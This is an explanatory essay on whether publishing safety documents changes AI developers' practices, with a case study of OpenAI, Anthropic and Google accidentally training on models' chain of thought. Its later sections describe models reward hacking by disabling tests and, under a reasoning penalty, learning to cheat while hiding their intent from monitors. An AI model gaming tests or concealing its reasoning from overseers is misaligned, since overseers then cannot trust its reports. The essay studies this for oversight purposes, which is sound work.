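# Does publishing research practices and safety documents change which research methods AI companies use?

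## What AI companies publish about their research, and how publishing could change it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publish documents on how they assess and limit the dangers of those models, and disclose some of how they train them. The documents are mainly for letting people outside the companies judge the risks, but publishing them may also affect the research. A company that has to describe its research methods may drop a careless one because readers would object to it. It may also move staff from useful work to work that looks good in the documents.

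Most of the material appears in three types of document. One is the safety framework, which sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy began as a pilot that September. METR counted twelve frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this version commits Anthropic to reporting on models it uses internally if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

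A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published one in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, ahead of the model's release. It contains detailed benchmark results (scores on standard sets of tasks) and evidence of a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. A risk report is a company's published argument about how dangerous its models currently are. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, for example, covers how fast the company's models are improving, among other topics. METR later reviewed the report's section on models that automate AI research.

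California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to write reports on their models.

### Practices and results

These documents contain both practice disclosure, which means publishing a company's methods, rules and plans, and outcome disclosure, which means publishing measured results, such as test scores or, in other industries, emissions and death rates. Anthropic's April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview has both. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic described a practice when it wrote about a 24-hour window for stress-testing the model's behaviour before wide use inside the company. It also disclosed an outcome when it put the average productivity gain of staff who used the model at a factor of four.

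A company that publishes a score has a reason to raise it and can choose how, but one that publishes its method has a reason to pick a method that reads well, however well it works. Methods are also harder to check. An outsider with access to a model can often rerun a test, but nobody can tell from the finished model whether its developer spent 24 hours or twenty minutes testing it before staff began to use it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that nobody can learn by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data in training, or what the workers who labelled the data earned.

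A published number can also describe a research practice. For example, Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish the share of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. A company could raise that share by having experts review more changes, or by having them spend less time on each one.

### Pressure, self-inspection and imitation

Publishing could improve research methods if outsiders press a company to change, if the company examines its own practices in order to describe them, or if rivals copy what they read. It could also do harm or have no effect. A company may move effort from work readers can't see to work it reports (substitution), or change the document without changing the work (decoupling). It may also withhold awkward facts or stop recording them, and it may do less novel research because rivals would share the gains.

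Publishing creates outside pressure only when readers object. A regulator, customer, journalist or prospective employee finds a weak practice in a document, and the company decides that changing the practice is easier than defending it. If this is what happens, changes should follow criticism and cluster on the points critics raised, and documents that nobody reads should change nothing. The timing alone is weak evidence, since a company may have already planned a change that it announces after a complaint.

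Self-inspection can work even if nobody reads the published document. Before a company can write that it logs what its internal models do, someone has to check whether the logs exist and whether anyone looks at them. That person may find that the logs are missing or unread, and fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues cite a related finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, though it concerns people awaiting an examiner rather than people drafting a document. If self-inspection works, companies should make changes before publication, including some on matters that no outsider had raised. A confidential report to a regulator should lead to about as many of these changes as a public report, since drafting either requires the same checks.

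Publishing could also change which methods a company's rivals use. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), two sociologists of organisations, observed that separate attempts to deal rationally with uncertainty often make the organisations in a field more alike. Nobody knows which tests would catch a dangerous AI model, so a company may well choose tests that a respected competitor has described. If so, a practice should appear at a second company after the first has published it, and should carry over accidental details, such as an odd threshold or a peculiar term. Similarity without such details is weak evidence of copying, since the same law may bind both companies, or staff may have moved from one to the other. A poor test can spread as easily as a good one if a leading company describes it with confidence.

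### What silence tells a reader

How much pressure a document can create depends partly on what readers infer from what it leaves out. Economists have argued that omissions should hurt the company that makes them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with a seller whose box can hold from zero to a hundred apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it but may not lie. If the seller keeps quiet, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six.

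Suppose several sellers make the same vague statement about products of different quality. A buyer who cannot tell the products apart offers a price between what an informed buyer would pay for the best and for the worst. The seller of the best product can get its full price by stating its exact quality, and so has no reason to stay vague. Once that seller discloses, the seller of the next best product faces the same choice. Eventually only the seller of the worst product stays vague, and buyers know it. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist. On these assumptions, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

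Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical and assume that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If AI companies worked under these conditions, readers would assume that a company had failed any safety test whose results it didn't publish, so companies would need little outside pressure to publish. Explaining why their methods would also improve takes one more small step, because Grossman's model treats product quality as fixed and covers only whether sellers disclose it. Once buyers can see quality and pay more for it, sellers have a reason to improve it.

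The conditions are demanding, though. Grossman assumed that statements cost almost nothing to make or check. He gave the weight of a diamond as an example of a statement that qualifies, and a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world as one that doesn't, because nobody can say what "best" means. A company's statement that it monitors its internal models for worrying behaviour is closer to the doctor's claim. For such cases Grossman proposed a warranty. A car maker who cannot prove that a car is well built, for example, can promise to pay if it breaks down. This works when breakdowns are easy to observe and the seller can afford to pay, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster that could ruin the company as well as its victims.

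Readers must also know that the company is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can detect concealment and can in effect verify the salesman's claim that he has nothing more to report. Milgrom left for others the case where the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman has, which is the usual case with AI. When a system card reports no result for a dangerous ability, the company may have withheld a bad result or never run the test, and readers may be unable to tell which.

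Readers' limited attention further restricts what they can learn from what a company publishes. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only *k* of *N* facts, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. Suppose a company runs twenty tests, but its readers have time for only five, so it reports its five best results. Readers can correctly infer that the other fifteen results were no better than the weakest of those five, but only if they know that the company ran twenty tests. Even then, they learn nothing more about the fifteen.

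Companies have more reason to withhold results when staying silent has few consequences. Signs of withholding would be gaps in a report where results are weak, tests that disappear from later reports after scores get worse, and leaked results that are less flattering than the published ones. Failing to record results at all is harder to detect and may do more damage, because the company then lacks the information too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own proposal, since a company that expects to publish what it finds may avoid looking too closely. Signs of this would be fewer written assessments, narrower tests and more business done orally, especially if these changes began when a duty to publish did.

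The law can strengthen developers' motive to stay vague. Shen and colleagues examine a California statute, AB 2013, that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. A developer who complies in full may give evidence to copyright owners or to people with privacy claims. The penalty for staying vague is at most $2,500 per violation, while a copyright suit could cost far more, so a developer might rationally choose to risk the penalty.

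Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has a reason not to publish, because rivals can learn from what it discloses. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. For example, Charnock and colleagues write that disclosing how a company divides its computing power would reveal its research strategy, and that describing what its internal models do could show competitors a use they had not thought of. If rivals can adopt a method as soon as it works, the company that paid to develop it keeps less of the benefit and has less reason to develop the next one. Companies would then probably spend less on new methods, rely more on familiar ones, and shift toward research that competitors cannot easily use. They might also describe their methods more vaguely, but that would be a change in what they disclose, not necessarily in how they do research.

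Copying spreads good safety methods but also lowers the reward for inventing them. How much that matters depends on the method. A company may be glad if rivals adopt a safety test that protects the whole industry's reputation, but may keep to itself a test that also makes its models more useful to customers.

Security is another, more respectable reason for companies to be vague. The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for more openness about internal models but concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. An attacker, or a misbehaving model, might learn what to avoid from a description of the safeguards, whereas a description of the training will generally expose no specific weakness.

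### Effort that readers can see

Even if a company publishes honestly and completely, readers may get less safety than before. The reason comes from a theory of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers paid this way will drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper also gives a cruder example, of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

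In their model a worker chooses a list of efforts *t*, one for each task, at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The employer gains *B*(*t*) but sees only noisy signals of the efforts, and pays a wage that rises with each signal at a rate α. The worker picks the efforts that make expected pay minus cost as large as possible. The employer, knowing this, looks for the pay rates that maximise

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα,

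where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. An effort that moves no signal earns nothing. If the worker's cost depends only on the total amount of attention given to all tasks, a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

The conclusion is that rewarding one task can do harm, even when that task is measured well, if the other tasks are hard to measure. The harder those tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

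Publishing documents is like raising α for whatever they show. The comparison is loose because readers have no contract with the company and instead reward it through sales, reputation or lenient regulation. But effort shifts in the same way, and a small invented example shows how large the shift can be.

Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to devote to safety. It puts *a* units into tests whose results it can display and *b* units into investigation that is hard to show, such as following up a strange result for weeks and perhaps finding nothing. Let the resulting safety be 2√*a* + 3√*b*. The square roots mean that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, and the larger number in front of √*b* makes investigation more valuable. A company that maximises safety divides its effort so that the last unit put into tests adds as much as the last unit put into investigation.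 This happens when 1/√*a* = 3/(2√*b*), or *b* = 2.25*a*. The company then puts 3.08 units into tests and 6.92 into investigation, for a safety of 11.40.

If the company publishes and readers see only the tests, their attention doubles the weight the company gives to *a*, so it maximises 4√*a* + 3√*b*. It then chooses *b* = 0.5625*a*, or 6.4 units for tests and 3.6 for investigation. The formula for actual safety has not changed, and it now gives 10.75.

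| Situation | Total effort | Tests (*a*) | Investigation (*b*) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company maximises safety | 10 | 3.08 | 6.92 | 11.40 |
| Readers see only the tests | 10 | 6.40 | 3.60 | 10.75 |
| Readers see only the tests, and total effort rises | 11.25 | 7.20 | 4.05 | 11.40 |

The company does more than twice as much testing as before, but its models are less safe. Publication can still make the models safer if it persuades the company to put more total effort into safety. If the split stays in the new proportion, safety grows with the square root of total effort, so the total has to rise by more than an eighth, to above about 11.25 units, for the models to be safer than they were before publication.

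The example assumes that the company had the best possible split before publication. If it had instead spent less than about 0.6 units on its tests, publication would raise safety even with the total unchanged. The result also depends on readers seeing none of the investigation. If publication doubled the weight of both activities, the company would go back to 3.08 and 6.92.

If a company is substituting, its published scores should therefore improve while unpublished measures of the same thing stay flat or get worse. It should also make less progress on a new test it did not expect than on familiar ones. Budgets and staff lists, where available, should show people moving toward reported work. Better published scores alone are not enough to tell substitution from real improvement, since both would produce them.

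Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should limit the damage by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another, and tying rewards more strongly to results in the first job. An AI company could similarly give open-ended investigation its own staff and budget, which the team that has to produce good numbers for the system card couldn't draw on.

### Documents that drift from the work

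Unlike substitution, which moves actual work, decoupling changes only the document. Meyer and Rowan gave the standard account in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital, school or company that has the expected structures gains legitimacy and money, and is more likely to survive.

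The expected structures, however, are too general to fit every case, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that enforced them all strictly would disrupt its work, and one that inspected itself closely would document its own failures. Organisations therefore separate their formal rules from their actual work. They keep their goals vague and substitute activities for results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Performance data are no longer visible, and inspections become ceremonial. As a result, organisations in the same industry can have similar formal structures but work very differently.

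In AI safety, it should be easy for a company to publish rules that have little effect on its work. Meyer and Rowan expected rules to be tied closely to work whose product outsiders can readily judge, and loosely to work with uncertain methods and results that are hard to appraise, such as that of research and development units. A company whose framework promises that a committee will review each model is promising a procedure, much as a hospital promises treatment rather than a cure. The committee can meet every time without reducing the risk.

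Decoupling need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and that showing confidence in public helps keep them committed to doing so. Informal practice may even be better than the written rule. A company may also remove a promise it never kept, which makes the document more accurate without changing the work.

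Detecting decoupling requires comparing what a company publishes with what it does. A company might announce a new review procedure while its logs, staffing and release decisions look the same as before. Or two companies might publish nearly identical frameworks, and an outsider with access might find that one runs its tests during training and the other runs them the day before release. Counting published commitments would miss both cases because the count covers only what companies publish.

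### The case for disclosure and what it needs

Policy advisers have recommended disclosure despite these dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, concluded that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Its "trust but verify" approach would combine published information with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection.

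The argument is most pressing for models that companies use on their own work. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that write a developer's code, generate training data, evaluate other models or carry out AI research. If such a model were misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or compromised, it could tamper with safety research or poison the data that trains its successor. Customers and independent testers can examine a public model, but outsiders know little about internal use beyond what the company tells them.

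Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to improve practice in two main ways. Companies like to be thought "best in class", so they have a reason to catch up when a competitor publicly shows better practice. And a company that has described a practice is more likely to stick to it, because others can check its later conduct against the description. They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, even when nobody can verify a report at the time, because the report will still be on record if a claim later proves false.

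This second argument is stronger for texts that make specific claims. A leaked log could disprove "An expert reviews every change to the training system", but not a claim as vague as "We take appropriate measures". The paper's own examples of weaknesses being discovered also had little to do with publication. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Because all of these testers had private access, the examples are good evidence for letting outsiders in but only indirect evidence for publishing.

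To reduce the risks of openness, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This protects trade secrets and safeguards, and the company still has to find out the facts about its own practices. But a rival cannot copy a method from a summary, and readers cannot rank companies whose summaries all sound alike, so much of the competition to be best in class would be lost. Competition can also lower standards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own, and that companies may treat any published standard as the most they need to do.

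Their practical proposal is modest. Companies would report whenever their internal use of models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They would prioritise four subjects: which behaviours they watch for and how they plan to respond, how much more capable their internal models are than their public ones, what safeguards they have, and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

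Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure in general, or at least of the disclosure requirements legislators tend to write. They describe three fallacies, each a gap between what is published and what publishing it is meant to achieve. They write about training data, but the same gaps can occur in other kinds of disclosure.

The specification gap is the difference between a rule's aim and the information the rule requires companies to disclose. For example, people can't learn whether a model was trained on their own personal details from a summary stating that the data include personal information. They would need to be able to ask about a particular item, and no current policy lets them do so. Sometimes no disclosure of the chosen type could achieve the rule's aim. Information about a dataset can't establish whether a model is unbiased, for example, because a representative dataset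 is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training, or introduce a bias of their own.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what companies report. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point to problems with enforcing those labels. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The authorities later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI regulator would have few experts, unlike the FDA, which had a staff of scientists. It would also have to check claims that are much harder to test than the contents of food, which a laboratory can analyse.

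The impact gap remains even when the information is right. Disclosure changes a company's conduct only if readers understand it, can compare companies and switch to an alternative, and respond in a way that pushes the company in the intended direction. American home buyers face 50 different disclosure forms for a federal loan, and the forms have not curbed predatory lending. Ordinary AI users are unlikely to read a system card, so Shen and colleagues put their hopes in intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups. METR already acts as an intermediary for internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

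A harder problem is that customers may have no alternative. If every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can collect, a customer who dislikes the practice can't switch to a better supplier. The same would be true of any weak safety method that all the leading companies used, however candidly they described it. And when readers do respond, companies may find an easier way to satisfy them than lawmakers intended. After American rules required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much sesame carries less risk of a penalty than declaring too little.

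## Training on a model's written reasoning: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have a second model check this chain of thought for misbehaviour. If the developer also lowers the score for bad reasoning during training, the model can learn to misbehave less, or just to write less about its misbehaviour. In the second case, it avoids the penalty in an easier way than the developer intended, like the food makers who faced the sesame rule.

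OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each said publicly that they avoid scoring a model's written reasoning, and each has reported doing it by accident. Their statements are dated and concern one specific method, so it is possible to ask whether publication came before or after the change in practice.

### How a penalty on reasoning teaches concealment

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a language model that reads the attempt. The score doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written if the grader is given only the finished work, but if it is also given the reasoning, training pushes the reasoning toward whatever the grader scores highly.

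A simplified example shows why this can backfire. Suppose a coding model can raise its score by *g* if it cheats, for instance by switching off the tests that its code should pass. The developer deducts λ whenever the model writes about cheating. The model can avoid the deduction by cheating without writing about it, but working without notes is harder and lowers its score by *c*. Compared with an honest attempt, open cheating changes the score by *g* − λ and silent cheating changes it by *g* − *c*. A large λ removes the incentive to cheat openly, but it doesn't affect silent cheating because it applies only to what the model writes. If *c* is smaller than *g*, silent cheating still scores higher than honest work. Honest work scores highest only on tasks where the model can't manage the cheat without writing it out.

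*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, published by OpenAI on 10 March 2025, reported the experiment that made this a practical concern. OpenAI trained a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks. The model received a partly written program and had to make all the tests pass, while an older model, GPT-4o, checked for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the commands and code changes, because the model in training often wrote out its plan, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". During training, that model found two cheats that worked in nearly all of the environments, and staff had to fix the flaws that allowed them.

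The researchers then used the monitor to penalise a model during training. The penalised model cheated less than the unpenalised one and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one pair of examples, the unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests and did so. The penalised model wrote inconclusive notes about the program's internals and then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing.

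The set-up made hiding easier than necessary, because the monitor that penalised cheating saw only the model's reasoning. A model could cheat in its actions without penalty if its reasoning didn't reveal it. A developer who also scored the actions would probably see less of this crude concealment. OpenAI still advised other developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning. It found that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell in practice when a model starts hiding its intent.

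In October 2026, Google also published figures from one of its own training runs, as part of its safety reporting on its model Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

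Anyone judging the run by the wording would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half, when it was rising. But the damage was smaller than in OpenAI's experiment, where a monitor reading the model's reasoning became nearly useless. If the model cheated 100 times at the start, and cheating grew in line with those features of the solutions, to 126 times, silent cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46 and open ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor could still have caught most of the cheating.

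Google also did a similar run after it had hidden the thoughts, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how fast the effect would appear in a large one.

### The order of the disclosures

OpenAI's March 2025 paper advised the industry and only implicitly described OpenAI's own practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published that August, included a more specific assurance from OpenAI, which told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning.

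That autumn Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they scored their models' written reasoning during training. He found Anthropic's silence the most striking, because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very thorough and had a section on how faithfully the model's reasoning reflected its thinking. He wanted people to put pressure on companies that left out important information, so that they would have a reason to publish even what made them look bad. Like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, he tentatively inferred that Anthropic might be scoring the reasoning and not want to admit it, but he thought it quite likely that the company had kept quiet by default.

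Anthropic answered in October, in its *System Card* for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025). It wrote that parts of the training of earlier models could in principle have penalised unwanted content in the reasoning, but that this was not the case for Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. The sceptical conclusion was therefore wrong about Sonnet 4.5, the model that had prompted it, but at least partly right about earlier models.

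Anthropic's next card, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November, left the subject out again, and a reader noticed. According to the list of changes in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic added a paragraph on 5 December to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Anthropic had therefore omitted a fact that was to its credit, which a seller never does in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. A busy company evidently can, so readers who assume every omission hides something bad will sometimes be wrong.

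The accidents became public in 2026. Redwood Research listed Anthropic's accidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning). Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the grading process. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported a different error in its April update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. That error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the model's training episodes, and it had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

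Redwood Research also listed an older case, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had exposed that model's reasoning in training because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. METR helped clarify the case.

OpenAI followed in May 2026. Its staff had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to search earlier training runs. Redwood Research recounts in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the search showed some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts).

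With its October report, Google became the last of the three companies to disclose its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy in *Gemini 4 Argon*. To keep monitoring useful, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google also urged other companies in the industry to preserve readable reasoning. A year earlier, Greenblatt had listed Google among the companies that said nothing.

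### Whether publication changed the training

Anthropic's reply to Greenblatt's complaint changed only what the company published. Anthropic had already trained Sonnet 4.5 without scoring its reasoning, and had released it, before he complained. Criticism of the model's system card therefore could not have led the company to drop its earlier practice.

Published research is one possible explanation. OpenAI's experiment had been out for about half a year, and in the Haiku 4.5 card Anthropic referred readers to another 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. If these papers persuaded Anthropic, publishing changed a research method. But in that case the company learned from an experimental finding, and a rule in a competitor's safety document might have had much less effect. The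 references alone don't show that the papers persuaded Anthropic, since a company can cite a paper to support a decision it has already made.

Events the following winter fit less well with the idea that describing a practice makes a company check it. Anthropic wrote in October and December 2025 that it did not train on the reasoning, but errors then caused it to do so with its next models. Finding the small error in Opus 4.6 gave the company an obvious reason to look for others, yet the larger error, also present in that model, carried over into Mythos Preview.

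The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggested reading exactly what the graders received in 100 randomly chosen samples. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that all 100 would be clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the small error, but a computer could search for errors of that kind by changing only the reasoning in many attempts and checking whether the score changes. Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of weeks.

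Redwood's explanation, which it calls wild speculation, is that many teams were building training environments separately and nobody was responsible for checking this point in all of them. If so, Anthropic meant what it wrote in its card, but its teams departed from the published rule without intending to.

OpenAI's check came before its disclosure. Nobody outside the company knew about the graders, so no critic could have demanded the report, and OpenAI could write it only because the scan had found something. Why OpenAI built the scan is less clear. It might have been learning from Anthropic, which had reported its 8% error only the month before. But that would have left OpenAI little time to build the scan, search old runs, run a series of experiments and repeat some of the training of GPT-5.4 Instant before it published.

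OpenAI's existing policy is the more likely origin. In March 2025 it had recommended against training on a model's reasoning, and in December it published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a set of tests of how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning. OpenAI followed two large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability on average, though it fell on some tasks where the model could succeed with less reasoning. When OpenAI discovered the accidental grading, it used its monitorability score to estimate the damage. Redwood had also heard, before any of this was public, that some OpenAI staff worked hard to keep the reasoning out of training.

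Publication may still have mattered, because the policy had been public from the start. A company that has told METR it applies no direct pressure has more to lose if a former employee shows otherwise. That may lead it to check carefully or to avoid checking.

Internal dates would help distinguish these explanations. If engineers began the scan before April 2026, Anthropic's report can't have prompted it. If they began it because someone drafting a system card asked whether the company's usual sentence was still true, self-inspection was the cause. It would also help to know whether Anthropic found its 8% error while writing the risk update or during ordinary engineering work.

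Which models a company scans is also evidence of why it scans them. A company that is mainly protecting a published promise would scan the models it writes system cards for, while one that relies on monitoring for its own safety would also scan the models it uses only internally. If a developer that publishes nothing on the subject ran the same scan, that would show that companies don't need publication to make them build one. Outsiders would need access to company records to learn most of this.

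### What "no direct pressure" leaves out

Even a company that checks thoroughly may reassure readers more than it should. Critics of OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5 worried that researchers would take it to mean that nothing in training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, when OpenAI might mean only that it had not done what it warned against in March 2025. When a developer invents a new safety technique, finding out whether it also makes the reasoning less candid takes a separate study. Until someone does that study, the developer can honestly say that it knows of no such pressure, which gives it a small reason to put the study off.

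Training can shape a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested one way this could happen. The researchers gave a model a task it couldn't solve honestly, because they had added a random number to the correct answer. To pass, the model had to tamper with the file that checked its answer or read the expected answer from it. They then penalised the model for mentioning the file in its final output. In one version, the judge was another language model that never saw the reasoning. The paper's title states its conclusion that such a penalty can spill over into the reasoning, where the model would also mention the file less. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that spillover has affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did.

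A model can also learn to write guarded reasoning from examples, even if its own reasoning is never scored. In the Haiku 4.5 card, Anthropic disclosed that early stages of training used reasoning text written by previous models, some of which may have had training that could have penalised what they wrote. Anthropic disclosed this right after its assurance about reinforcement learning, which made the assurance weaker but much more informative.

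Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its output and sometimes thinks in the output, so training on the output affects both. The 8% error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science problems. A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested that testers could measure the error's effect by comparing how much the affected models control what they write in their reasoning on those tasks and on programming.

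Readers can therefore learn only a limited amount from a company's published rule against training on reasoning, because the rule covers one cause of unreadable reasoning. A company can follow it fully while the reasoning becomes less useful for other reasons, such as a change of architecture. For this reason, Redwood thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on the rule.

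Publishing test results would get closer to what readers want to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommended in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) that developers agree on standard tests of monitorability, run them and report the scores with their models. It also advised developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice", but allowed that scoring a model's reasoning step by step might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

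OpenAI has since made much of its test suite public, except for tests that depend on private or restricted data. But good tests are scarce. Anthropic wrote in the Haiku 4.5 card that its best measures of faithful reasoning work only if a model sometimes behaves badly, and that its recent models did so too rarely. Weaknesses can also go unnoticed for lack of a test. According to Cheng, nobody knew when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its chain of thought, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this.

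The Forum did not recommend that companies publish the reasoning itself. If the public could read it, companies would come under pressure to clean it up, and the easiest way to do that is to train the model to write more presentable thoughts, so publishing more could make the research method worse. OpenAI had seen the same problem in March 2025 and suggested that a separate model summarise or clean the reasoning for users, leaving the original unchanged. Anthropic let users of Haiku 4.5 read the whole chain of thought in the vast majority of cases, and so exposed itself to some of the pressure that the Forum warned about.

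Anthropic did avoid penalising a model's remarks in a related case, the training of Opus 4.5. Its previous model had often written during safety tests that it was probably being tested, which made the results harder to trust. Penalising such remarks would have been a simple way to make them less common. Anthropic reported that it instead removed training material it suspected of causing the problem and did nothing to discourage the remarks directly. It also published the unflattering result that they were about as common as before by the end of training. Its choice of method suggests that the policy of leaving the reasoning alone had some influence inside the company, at least where staff had it in mind.

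### What the reports allowed outsiders to judge

When OpenAI disclosed the accidental grading, it also argued that the grading had probably done little harm. Its main evidence was that graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady over the affected part of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

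Redwood Research, which had seen a draft, mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts were about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader might mark it down each time. Since the grader scored 1.5% of all trajectories, this would happen in 15 of every million (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

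Even fifteen in a million can be a large amount in training a leading model, because the training is enormous. Redwood supposed, for illustration, that the run contained ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the cases it scored, that would still affect 1.5 billion tokens, and a 1% change is too small for OpenAI's comparison of graders to rule out. OpenAI could have narrowed the uncertainty by publishing how much reinforcement learning it had done. It withheld the figure as commercially sensitive, which is an ordinary reason for withholding information, but the omission weakened the safety argument available to readers. Redwood considered the figure the most important fact missing from the report.

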